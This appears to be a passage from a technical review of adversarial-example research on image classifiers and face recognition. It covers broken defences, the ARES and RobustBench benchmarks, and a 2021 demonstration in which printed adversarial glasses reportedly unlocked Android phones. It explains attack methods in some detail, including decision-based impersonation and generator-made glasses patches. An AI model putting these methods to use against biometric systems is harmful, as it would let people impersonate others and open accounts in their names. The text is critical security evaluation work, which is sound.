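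The images HGD produced contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images it was meant to clean. The denoiser removed some of the attacker's perturbation but added one of its own, which pushed the classifier back towards the right answer. It had learned this correction from a fixed set of attacks, so there was little reason to expect it to work on a perturbation designed to counter the denoiser.

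### The best average and a poor worst case

For the competition, TSAIL took four public classifiers, trained a feature-guided denoiser for each on 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the four sets of logits. After the final round, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated a worst-case score for each defence, which is its accuracy against whichever attack hurt it most:

$$\text{worst case of } d = \min_{a \in A} \frac{\#\{k : d(a(I_k)) = y_k\}}{N}$$

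| Place | Team | Average score | Worst-case score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | TSAIL | 0.953 | 0.118 |
| 2 | iyswim | 0.924 | 0.252 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 0.915 | 0.267 |
| 4 | erko | 0.912 | 0.292 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 0.911 | 0.068 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 0.872 | 0.536 |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 0.773 | 0.019 |

One of the submitted attacks therefore fooled the winning defence on 88% of images. This hardly affected the ranking, because each of the 145 attacks counted for less than 1% of the average. Without that attack, TSAIL's defence would have averaged 0.959 instead of 0.953. Many of the other attacks were weak, and even the organisers' baseline, which came 56th, withstood them 77% of the time.

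Someone who wants to get past a particular system will look for a method that works against it, which may not be the strongest method overall. An average over attacks would be a good measure of security if attackers chose their methods at random.

The defence ranked 24th had the best worst-case score. Its average was 8 points lower than TSAIL's, but its worst case was 42 points higher. Even its worst-case score of 0.536 probably overstates its robustness, because none of the attackers had seen the defence.

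### Attacking through the denoiser

Liao and colleagues wrote that HGD made a classifier more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks. In their white-box tests, however, the attacker knew about the classifier but not the denoiser. The researchers computed the adversarial images on Inception v3 alone, then denoised and classified them. They concede in a footnote that these are really "oblivious attacks", Carlini and Wagner's term for attacks by someone who doesn't know that a defence is in place.

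Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran the missing test in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. They assumed an attacker who knew the denoiser as well as the classifier, and used the code and trained weights that the Tsinghua researchers had released. A defence with no usable gradient would have required an approximation, but the denoiser is an ordinary neural network. The gradient passes straight through it by the chain rule:

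$$\nabla_{x^*} J(f(\hat{x}), y) = \left(I - \frac{\partial D_w}{\partial x^*}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}} J(f(\hat{x}), y)$$

I is the identity matrix, and standard software computes the whole expression automatically. Athalye and Carlini then ran projected gradient descent (PGD), which is I-FGSM from a random starting point within the budget. They did not have to adapt it in any other way.

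With a perturbation budget of 4, the attack reduced the logits-guided denoiser's accuracy to 0%, and the targeted version produced the attacker's chosen label every time. Liao and colleagues had reported 75.2% accuracy at the same budget in their "white-box" test.

Liao and colleagues argued that defences against black-box attacks are more desirable because white-box attacks are less likely in practice. This is reasonable for a company that keeps its model secret. Athalye and Carlini replied that a black-box attacker may also know that a defence exists and lack only its exact parameters. In their experience, defences that fail white-box tests also tend to fail black-box ones.

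The competition result still supports the narrow claim that the denoiser stopped most of the transfer attacks that people wrote in 2017 without having seen it. Even that protection was probably temporary, since the group's own translation-invariant attack worked well in 2019 against a set of defences that included the denoiser.

### Three more defences

Pang was the first author of three defence papers published at leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. The second and third list RealAI among the authors' affiliations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested all three in a study of thirteen published defences. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the column for the model without the defence, the first two rows use the original papers' attacks and the third uses an untargeted attack.

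| Defence | Budget (0–1 scale) | Without the defence | Original claim | Tramèr and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 23.4% | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss | 0.031 | 3.6% | 24.8% | under 0.5% |
| Mixup inference | 0.031 | 42.5% | about 57% | 43.9% |

#### Ensemble diversity

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to make it harder for an attack to transfer from one member of an ensemble to another. They trained three small networks to choose the right answer but spread their remaining probability over different wrong ones. Given a picture of a dog, one network might assign 70% to "dog" and split the rest between "car", "frog" and "ship", while another splits it between "plane", "truck" and "cat". An attacker then has no single wrong label that all the networks already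 favour.

To measure the disagreement, they removed each network's probability for the correct label and scaled the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(M^\top M)$$

This is the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 0 when any two networks spread their remaining probability in the same way and 1 when all the vectors are at right angles. Training rewards a high value and some uncertainty in the combined prediction.

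Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of the results because the diverse ensemble did better under one attack than an adversarially trained ensemble, which they thought unlikely. I-FGSM also tended to be more effective than PGD, although the two attacks differ only in where they start. However, the two figures they compared for the ensembles, 30.4% and 27.8%, come from different attacks. The diverse ensemble was ahead under I-FGSM, by 31.0% to 27.8%, but behind under PGD, by 30.4% to 32.8%.

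The cause was that the attacks stopped too early. Pang and colleagues had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. An attack that starts from the original image can just reach the edge of the budget in that time. One that starts from a random point may have up to twice as far to go. Tramèr and colleagues started from the original evaluation code and strengthened the attack bit by bit:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
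| --- | --- |
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack added | 5% |
| The different attack repeated | 0% |

The other attack starts with a badly distorted image that the model misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. It helped because it could find examples that PGD missed. Pang and colleagues had also used several attacks, but three of them, including the group's own momentum attack, were so similar that they were likely to fail together. In this white-box test, the momentum attack was slightly weaker than PGD and left the ensemble with 52.1% accuracy.

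#### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

A classifier turns an image into a list of features before choosing a label. Ordinary training rewards it for scoring the right label above the others, which can leave the features of each class thinly spread. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* that dense clusters would help, because each image would then have more examples of its own class nearby to learn from. They fixed one centre μ_y for each class y, placed the centres as far apart as possible, and trained the network to move the features z of each image towards the right one:

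$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z - \mu_y\|_2^2$$

At test time, the model assigns each image the label with the nearest centre. It was 92.7% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, about the same as with ordinary training.

Tramèr and colleagues found that this made the usual attack loss almost useless. The score for the chosen label was typically near 0 and the others near −200. The standard loss converts scores into probabilities, so each wrong label gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, which leaves the attacker no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant doesn't change any of the model's answers, but it reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%.

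They then ignored the probabilities and moved each image's features directly towards the centre of a wrong class. They tried every wrong class in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues also say that the original paper contains no analysis of adaptive attacks, but the published version has a section on them. Pang and colleagues moved the features away from the centre of the correct class or towards that of a target class, and their 24.8% comes from one of these attacks. The most obvious difference between the two papers' attacks is that Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes for each image. Neither paper measures the effect of this difference separately.

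The paper had passed many of the checks that researchers recommend. Pang and colleagues tested five kinds of threat, restarted PGD from several random points, and found that 100 or 200 steps did no better than 50. To rule out gradient masking, they also ran an attack that doesn't use gradients. As they gave it more computation, its results approached those of the white-box attack. They took this as evidence that the robustness was real, but it showed only that the two attacks were about equally effective.

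#### Mixup inference

Some developers train classifiers on blends of two images and give them correspondingly blended labels, a technique called mixup. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) extended the blending to the moment of classification in *Mixup Inference*. The defence mixes the input x with several random clean images s_k, classifies each blend and averages the answers:

$$\tilde{x}_k = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)s_k$$

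Tramèr and colleagues report that λ was 0.6 throughout the experiments. The version of the defence they tested used 15 clean images from classes other than the one the model first predicted.

Pang and colleagues gave two reasons why blending should work. The first is that it shrinks the perturbation, so a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale becomes 4.8. But blending shrinks the original image by the same factor, which weakens the argument. The second is that blending moves the perturbation onto a very different picture, where it may no longer have the intended effect. This assumes that the attacker hasn't planned for the blending.

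Much of the original evaluation used oblivious attacks, as the HGD paper had two years earlier. Pang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting images, but if each run fails, there is little reason to expect their average to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the attack and averaged the gradients at every step, so that each step worked against many blends. Fifty steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%.

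Mixup inference was the only one of the three defences that kept substantial accuracy under attack, but almost all of that accuracy came from the underlying model, which had gone through a form of adversarial training and scored 42.5% on its own. Mixup inference added at most 1.4 points, and Tramèr and colleagues think that more attack steps or repetitions would have reduced accuracy further.

### Why the tests missed the attacks

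Tramèr and colleagues reported that the share of defence papers with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They still broke or weakened all thirteen defences, using only techniques that others had already published. The original tests had failed for different reasons, so no single stronger attack would have exposed every problem. Testing the ensemble properly required a longer attack, while the center loss required a different objective and mixup inference required averaging at a different point.

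Like Carlini and colleagues a year earlier, they conclude that each defence needs its own attack, which should be as simple as possible. They add that success against a fixed list of attacks proves little, because one can always build a weak defence that stops any given attack. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits these guidelines with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that gain attention. It names adversarial training as one of the few methods to keep any advantage under such tests.

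Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and that reviewers at major conferences had accepted. Every one fell short of its claims, so the study does not show that the Tsinghua group was worse at building defences than its peers. Tramèr and colleagues also say that some of the techniques may still be useful. One such possibility is the center loss combined with adversarial training, for which they did not report a new test. Pang and colleagues had claimed 55.0% for this combination, against 53.9% for adversarial training alone.

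Tramèr and colleagues contacted each paper's authors before publishing. They received confirmation of the results for twelve of the thirteen papers and no reply for the other. They don't name the exception, but at least two of the three Tsinghua papers must be among the twelve.

The need for a custom attack makes it harder to compare many defences automatically. AutoAttack, a leading automated set of attacks, had evaluated four of the same thirteen defences, but it only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

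## 2019–2023: measuring robustness with the ARES benchmark

Researchers usually report robustness as one number, the robust accuracy at one perturbation budget. That budget is a convention, and choosing a different one can reverse the ranking of two models. In December 2019 the Tsinghua group published a benchmark that measured accuracy over a range of budgets, and it released the software as ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety). Most of the field instead adopted *RobustBench* (2020), by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, which kept the single number but made it harder to inflate.

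### Why one figure can mislead

Suppose an attacker finds, for each of five photographs, the smallest change that makes a model give a wrong answer. On the 0–255 scale, the sizes are 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 for model A, and 2, 3, 11, 14 and 16 for model B. The model still classifies a photograph correctly at any budget below that photograph's figure, which gives these robust accuracies:

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
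| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100% | 60% |
| 8 | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | 0% | 40% |

Testing only at 4 would make A look more robust, while testing only at 8 would make B look more robust. Another common measure, the median size of the smallest successful change, is 7 for A and 11 for B. It therefore favours B and doesn't show that two of the photographs need almost no change to fool B.

Two studies disagreed about whether Transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, an older kind of network that scans an image with small filters. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the disagreement to the different budgets the two studies used.

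### Two robustness curves

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, proposed two curves to replace the single figure. For a classifier C, an attack A with budget ε, and N test images, the accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(A_\varepsilon(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the classifier gets the altered image right and 0 otherwise. The accuracy–budget curve plots this value for every ε. To draw it, the group used a binary search to find the smallest budget r_i at which the attack succeeds on each image. The height of the curve at ε is then the share of images with r_i above ε, as in the example with five photographs. The shortcut assumes that an attack which succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. That is true of a perfect attack, but real attacks sometimes break the rule.

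The accuracy–strength curve shows accuracy against the number of steps or queries the attacker uses, with the budget held fixed. Dong and colleagues consider a defence more resistant if it takes 100 steps to break rather than 10, even if accuracy falls to zero in both cases. The difference matters when each query costs money or risks detection, but it hardly matters to a white-box attacker, who can run another 90 steps.

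The accuracy–strength curve is probably more useful as a check on the test. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the attack stopped too early, as it did in the group's own test of ensemble diversity. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the test was sound, as the earlier center loss results had shown.

### The 2019 benchmark

Six of the benchmark's seven authors worked at Tsinghua. The seventh, Zihao Xiao, was at RealAI, which also sold a commercial testing platform.

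The group tested 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. Two had no defence. The other 14 included several defences that earlier attacks had already broken, because the group wanted to see how they behaved against other kinds of attacker. The paper lists 15 attacks, but three methods appear twice, as white-box attacks and as transfer attacks. Six of the attacks query the target model. In four, the attacker sees the model's probabilities, and in the other two only its final label. The group ran targeted and untargeted versions where the method allowed it, and limited either the L-infinity or the L2 norm of the perturbation.

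The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, as accuracy in per cent with an L-infinity budget of 8. NES and NAttack both query the model for its probabilities, up to 20,000 times. NES uses these probabilities to estimate the gradient, while NAttack uses them to learn which random changes are likely to succeed.

| Model | Unaltered images | FGSM | I-FGSM | I-FGSM, transferred | NES | NAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
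| No defence | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 84.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 58.9 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 60.0 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| Ensemble diversity | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 71.4 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

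Adversarial training produced the most robust models, but they were less accurate on unaltered images. It also improved robustness to L2 attacks, even though the models had not been trained on them. In white-box tests, TRADES was more robust than the other adversarially trained model at a budget of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, but less robust at 0.15. These budgets are about 13 and 38 on the 0–255 scale, so the order probably reverses only once the changes are easy to see.

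Random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions. It did better than TRADES against NES because the noise spoils gradient estimates made from queries. An attacker with the weights can average the noise away, and I-FGSM reduced the defense's accuracy to 23.5%. NAttack, which also works without the weights, was much more effective than NES, so the protection against query-based attacks depended on the attacker's method.

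The group's ensemble-diversity defence matched PGD-based adversarial training under FGSM, but its accuracy fell to 12.2% under I-FGSM, a white-box attack, and to 2.4% under NAttack, a query attack. A query attack has less information than a white-box attack, so when it does better, the white-box attack has probably missed some adversarial examples. The published figures therefore already gave reason to doubt this defence, which Tramèr and colleagues broke the next year.

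The transfer results are harder to interpret. Even the undefended network kept 70.3% accuracy, but the group had computed those adversarial examples on TRADES, and Croce and colleagues later found that examples made on robust models transfer poorly to ordinary ones. The choice of source model also complicates the findings on momentum and input diversity, which improved transfer on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues suggest that I-FGSM is more likely to overfit its source model on ImageNet because the images are larger. However, their ImageNet source model was an ordinary ResNet-152, so the type of source model changed along with the image size.

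### The ARES software

The group wrote its own software because the CleverHans, Foolbox and ART libraries each had fewer than ten of the 15 attacks, and none of them produced the two curves. The group also used the original code and trained weights for each defence, to avoid the errors that critics had found in DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark. DEEPSEC had tested defences with adversarial examples computed on undefended models, and some of its implementations were wrong. Such mistakes are still common. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that public libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, which can weaken the attacks without anyone noticing.

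The group opened the ARES repository in March 2020 under its GitHub account, thu-ml. The first version came with eight trained models for each of the two datasets. According to thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, the current version runs on PyTorch, a common machine learning framework, and also supports adversarial training and attacks on object detectors.

### ARES-Bench and natural changes

In 2023 Liu and colleagues presented ARES-Bench, a much larger study of 55 ImageNet models. The team included researchers from Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, and Dong and Zhu listed RealAI as a second affiliation. The team compared convolutional networks with Transformers, and ordinary training with three alternatives: pre-training on a larger labelled dataset, self-supervised learning (which needs no labels), and adversarial training. They kept the accuracy–budget curve but dropped the accuracy–strength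 curve, and used only white-box and transfer attacks.

ARES-Bench also tests natural robustness, which is a model's accuracy on images that differ from its training data but are not designed to fool it. Three of the ten datasets used are ordinary ImageNet test sets. The other seven contain unfamiliar backgrounds and camera angles, photographs that an older network misclassified, artwork, sketches, and corruptions such as blur and bad weather.

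The table compares some of the models. The last two columns average the scores over all ten datasets.

| Architecture | AutoAttack accuracy after adversarial training, budget 4 | Natural score, ordinary training | Natural score, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 34.1 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-152 (convolutional) | 46.7 | 38.0 | 35.8 |
| ConvNeXt-S (convolutional) | 54.3 | 47.7 | 41.2 |
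| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 60.1 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| ViT-B (Transformer) | 49.7 | 35.8 | 39.1 |
| Swin-B (Transformer) | 57.3 | 46.7 | 42.0 |

#### Architecture

The most robust model was Swin-L, a Transformer, with 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network that borrows design features from Transformers, was 2.2 points behind, a gap that could be chance because the tests used 1,000 images. Liu and colleagues conclude that features the two newer designs share, such as splitting the image into patches, matter more for robustness than self-attention, the mechanism that defines a Transformer. ConvNeXt-S also did better than the older and slightly larger ResNet-152, which supports this conclusion. Part of that gap may come from training, because some newer training techniques do not suit ResNets.

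ResNet-152 is also a better example of a rank swap than TRADES is. The version that Liu and colleagues trained at a budget of 4 kept 46.7% at that budget, while an older version trained at 16 kept 41.0%. The older version was ahead at a budget of 8. Budgets of 4 and 8 are both common, and each version did better than the other at the one closer to its own training budget.

#### Natural robustness

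Adversarial training made most models worse at handling natural changes in images. ConvNeXt-L's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 14.1% on the photographs chosen for their difficulty, but rose from 53.5% to 59.4% on artwork and cartoons. Liu and colleagues attribute this to adversarially trained models relying more on shape and less on texture. When they removed fine detail from test images, they found that these models needed less of it to classify the images correctly. Relying on shape seems to help a model recognize a cartoon of a dog, but not a dog photographed from an odd angle.

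RobustBench's results on CIFAR-10 look more favourable, with adversarially trained models often doing better than ordinary ones on corrupted images, especially if trained with an L2 limit. On ImageNet, however, the corruption score of a ResNet-50 fell from 23.3 to 15.3 after adversarial training, so the benefit on small images does not carry over reliably to larger ones.

#### Pre-training and the training recipe

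Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, greatly improved natural robustness. It raised the average score of ViT-L, a large Transformer, from 35.4 to 57.4. It helped adversarial robustness much less. Starting adversarial training from a pre-trained Swin-B made the training faster but raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 57.3% to 57.4%. Starting from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, reduced ViT-B's accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

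The details of adversarial training mattered more. Liu and colleagues added common techniques one at a time to a Swin-S model that began at 48.7%. Random image transformations brought it to 49.7%, mixup to 54.9%, slightly softened labels to 55.4%, and averaging the weights over time to 55.6%. Mixup accounted for most of the gain, though it had added almost nothing as a test-time defence.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

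RobustBench ranks models at one fixed L-infinity budget, which is 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. It tests them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses a loss that does not change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant, which addresses a weakness that had made the center loss look robust. The third attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model. Each attack runs on the images that the previous ones failed to alter successfully, so the score is

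$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : C(a(x_i)) = y_i \text{ for every attack } a\}}{N}$$

A weak attack can't raise this score, as it could in the 2017 competition.

RobustBench's leaderboard from late 2020 gives 44.04% for PGD-based adversarial training and 53.08% for TRADES. The 2019 Tsinghua table's lowest figures for the same defences are 48.3% and 55.8%. The models are probably the same, since their architectures match and their accuracies on unaltered images are nearly identical. Some of the difference arises because RobustBench counts an image as lost if any attack succeeds, but Croce and colleagues also criticise the Tsinghua benchmark for leaving out some of the best attacks and defences. They add that it gave a defence a higher score than its inventors had claimed in a few cases.

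The same leaderboard lists the center loss at 43.48%. This must be the version with adversarial training, for which Pang and colleagues had claimed 55.0%.

#### How each benchmark handles adaptive attacks

In 2019, the Tsinghua group accepted any kind of defence and adapted its white-box attacks by approximating missing gradients and averaging random ones. It otherwise used the same attack settings for every model. These adaptations handle the best-known forms of gradient masking, but they don't replace an attack designed for a particular defence, as the results for ensemble diversity show.

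RobustBench excludes the defences that most often need such an attack. To be included, a model must have usable gradients, give the same output every time for the same image, and run no optimisation process during classification. Random self-ensemble and mixup inference would both fail the second condition. These restrictions make the scores more reliable, but RobustBench does not show how robust the excluded defences are.

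Some admitted models still need a custom attack to measure their robustness accurately. AutoAttack estimated 18.50% accuracy under attack for one defence whose inventors had claimed 52.4%, but repeating Square Attack from 30 starting points reduced the estimate to 7.40%. Croce and colleagues then added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the white-box result. They also invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and list both the AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

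#### Which benchmark the field adopted

By the 2021 version of Croce and colleagues' paper, the leaderboard had more than 120 evaluations, and other researchers were using it to identify the best current models. The Tsinghua group used AutoAttack as its main white-box attack in 2023 and took several of its comparison models from RobustBench. Liu and colleagues still draw accuracy–budget curves, but they also report a single AutoAttack score at a budget of 4, which is the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet. A fixed budget and a common attack make it easy to compare a new model with older ones, which is probably why most researchers accepted the loss of information.

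### Is ARES still in use?

The ARES repository was still public in March 2026, with 190 code changes in total and no formal releases, but it does not appear to be actively maintained. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, listed 14 open issues and dated the last code change to 15 October 2023. RobustBench was more active, with a code change in March 2025 and a new package release that April, according to Ecosyste.ms.

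The evidence on use is weaker. ARES had 501 stars on GitHub in March 2025, and RobustBench had 735 in August 2025. Users rarely remove their stars, so the counts reflect interest since 2020 and are a poor measure of how many researchers run ARES today.

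## 2019–2023: attacks on face recognition and phone unlocking

The ARES tests used image classifiers with public weights, but in face recognition the same researchers could attack systems that companies had already sold. Between 2019 and 2023, teams from Tsinghua and RealAI fooled commercial face-matching services, then phones and door-entry systems. In the best-known case, in January 2021, RealAI's testers reportedly unlocked 19 Android phones while wearing glasses with a printed pattern. This result is less informative than it sounds because an ordinary photograph could already unlock many Android phones.

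### How a face scanner decides

Face verification means deciding whether two images show the same person. A phone does this when it compares the face in front of it with the one its owner enrolled. A neural network f turns each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the software measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

$$s(x^a, x^b) = \frac{f(x^a) \cdot f(x^b)}{\|f(x^a)\| \, \|f(x^b)\|}$$

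It accepts the two images as the same person if s is above a threshold δ.

In a dodging attack, the attacker tries not to be recognised, for example by a surveillance camera. In an impersonation attack, the attacker tries to pass as a specific person, which is what unlocking a stolen phone requires. Suppose the similarity threshold is 0.3, two photographs of the owner score 0.7, and a stranger scores 0.05 against the owner. The owner has to lower the score by 0.4 to dodge, and the stranger has to raise it by just over 0.25 to impersonate the owner. Attackers can use FGSM and its successors for either purpose by replacing the classification loss with the similarity score.

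### Attacking with only yes-or-no answers

Commercial face recognition systems do not reveal their gradients, and many reveal only whether they accept a face. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that needs only this decision. It starts with an image that the system already accepts as the target, such as the target's own photograph. It then gradually changes the image to resemble the attacker's photograph, keeping only changes that the system still accepts, until the image looks like the attacker but still passes as the target.

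Choosing the changes is the hard part, because in a space with many dimensions a random step is nearly always at right angles to the direction the attacker wants, so it rarely brings the image closer. Dong and colleagues proved that the chance of an improvement has an upper limit proportional to 1/n², where n is the number of values in the image (37,632 in their case). They therefore biased each step towards the attacker's photograph, searched a space of only 6,075 dimensions, and favoured directions that had worked before.

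The table compares their evolutionary attack with two earlier ones in impersonation tests on ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model. Each figure is the typical change to a pixel value on the 0–255 scale, converted from the mean squared error in the paper.

| Queries | Evolutionary attack | Boundary attack | Optimisation attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.3 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 24.5 | 21.3 |
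| 10,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The method helps most when the number of queries is limited. With 100,000 queries, the older boundary attack works almost as well.

The researchers also attacked a public face verification service run by Tencent, which employed three of the seven authors. They used ten pairs of faces, up to 10,000 queries each, and an acceptance threshold they chose themselves. The attack worked, but the typical change was 12.9, about eight times what was needed for ArcFace with as many queries. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the gap suggests that results on research models can overstate how easy a commercial system is to fool. Thousands of queries are also impossible on a phone that asks for a passcode after a few failures, so an attacker there has to rely on transfer.

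### RobFR, a benchmark for faces

In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) applied ARES's approach to face verification. They tested 15 ordinary models, nine defended models and two commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent, and judged the commercial services' robustness unacceptable.

The ordinary models were all at least 98.2% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs, but they were not robust. Under I-FGSM, the median size of the smallest successful change was between 1.1 and 1.8 on the 0–255 scale for dodging, and between 0.8 and 1.4 for impersonation. Larger networks tended to be slightly more robust, and the choice of training loss mattered less than the architecture.

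In Yang and colleagues' white-box tests, impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 models, although they describe impersonation as harder. The match threshold probably explains much of this. For ArcFace it corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.28, so a stranger's face doesn't have to become very similar to the target's to be accepted. Impersonation does seem harder when the attacker has to rely on transfer from another model, as later tests on commercial services showed.

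Adversarial training raised the median smallest change to about 10, but it also reduced accuracy on unaltered faces to between 85.0% and 91.3%, compared with at least 98% for the ordinary models. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the LFW pairs match. A phone maker would find the lower accuracy hard to accept, because honest users unlock their phones many times a day and most never meet an attacker.

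The group also found that different face models rely on different parts of the face, which makes attacks harder to transfer between them. To counter this, it hid small random squares around the eyes, nose and other landmarks while computing the attack, so that the result depended less on the region the source model relied on most.

### Glasses made of facial features

All of these attacks set pixel values exactly, but someone standing in front of a camera can't do that. A printer reproduces colours imperfectly, the lighting changes them further, and the pattern looks different whenever the head turns. Many systems also run an anti-spoofing or liveness check, which looks for signs of a print, a screen or a mask instead of a live person. The attacker has to pass both this check and the face match with the same object.

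The usual method is an adversarial patch, which covers only part of the face but may change it visibly. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021), Xiao, Gao and colleagues, mainly from RealAI, Tsinghua and Ant Financial, worked on patches shaped like a glasses frame. They found that patches overfit the source model, much as I-FGSM perturbations do. When they allowed larger changes, transfer first improved and then got worse.

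To solve this, the researchers considered only patches that a face generator could produce. The generator is a neural network trained to make realistic pictures of faces, so every patch consists of plausible eyes, eyebrows and skin. Different recognition models respond to such features in similar ways, which should help the attack to transfer. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the generator with one trained on pictures of cars. The car patches still fooled the source model 98.5% of the time, but fooled CosFace, another face model, only 9.5% of the time. The face patches fooled CosFace about 58% of the time.

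The next table shows how often each pattern passed as the target on two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun. The researchers used ArcFace as the source model and added the patterns digitally.

| Pattern in the glasses region | Face++ | Aliyun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target's own features, simply pasted on | 24.3% | 9.0% |
| Momentum attack | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| Momentum, input diversity and blurring | 19.0% | 6.5% |
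| The same, starting from the target's face | 25.3% | 7.5% |
| Face generator | 34.3% | 17.0% |

Dodging was much easier. The generated patches dodged Face++ 79.8% of the time and Aliyun 99.0% of the time.

Pasting on a piece of the target's photograph, which takes no machine learning, worked better than the group's momentum attack. An experiment with adversarial glasses therefore needs a comparison with ordinary printed features to show how much the algorithm contributed.

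Xiao and colleagues also printed the glasses, but only one volunteer wore them, to impersonate three people. The paper reports similarity scores instead of success rates. The averages were 12.0 to 27.2 (out of 100) on CosFace and 22.8 to 33.4 on FaceNet. Yang and colleagues had calculated thresholds for the public versions of these models that correspond to about 25 and 42. If Xiao and colleagues used the same versions, only one of the six averages would have counted as a match.

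### The phone demonstration of January 2021

RealAI's phone test was far more successful, at least as the press reported it. According to *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021), the team started with a photograph of the target and used an algorithm to generate a pattern for the area around the eyes. Testers printed the pattern, attached it to a glasses frame and looked at the phone. They tried 20 phones and unlocked all 19 Android models within 15 minutes, but not the iPhone 11. The Android phones came from the five largest Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to flagships, including one released the previous month.

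The glasses also passed the face checks of some government and financial apps, and the testers opened a bank account online in the target's name. RealAI said the algorithm was difficult to develop but warned that anyone could use it if a hacker published it. The company recommended that face recognition apps add a module to detect adversarial examples. It had a commercial interest in this advice because it sold face-security products.

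Kang does not name the phones, describe the algorithm, mention any independent reproduction, or say whether RealAI warned the manufacturers and how they replied. The pattern resembles the one in Xiao and colleagues' paper, which has RealAI authors and appeared the same year, but Kang does not connect the two.

BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, a repost and so a weaker source, adds that the team enrolled the same face on every phone. If so, the 19 successes are not independent, because some pairs of people are easier to confuse than others, and a pattern that suits one pair may work on many phones with similar software. The result would then show that the attack can work on a wide range of phones, but not how often it would work for a random thief and owner.

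The security firm IOActive (2025) tested phones that rely on a single selfie camera and reported a more informative measure, the spoof acceptance rate. This is the share of fake attempts that a phone accepts, and it comes from Google's requirements for Android devices.

A bigger problem is that Kang mentions no attempt to unlock the phones with an ordinary photograph. The Dutch consumer association had already tested 110 models, and according to Tom's Guide's *See Which Phones Can Be Unlocked by Photos*, a photograph fooled dozens of the Android models but none of the iPhones. An ordinary photograph might therefore have unlocked some of RealAI's 19 phones without the adversarial pattern.

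### What depth sensing changes

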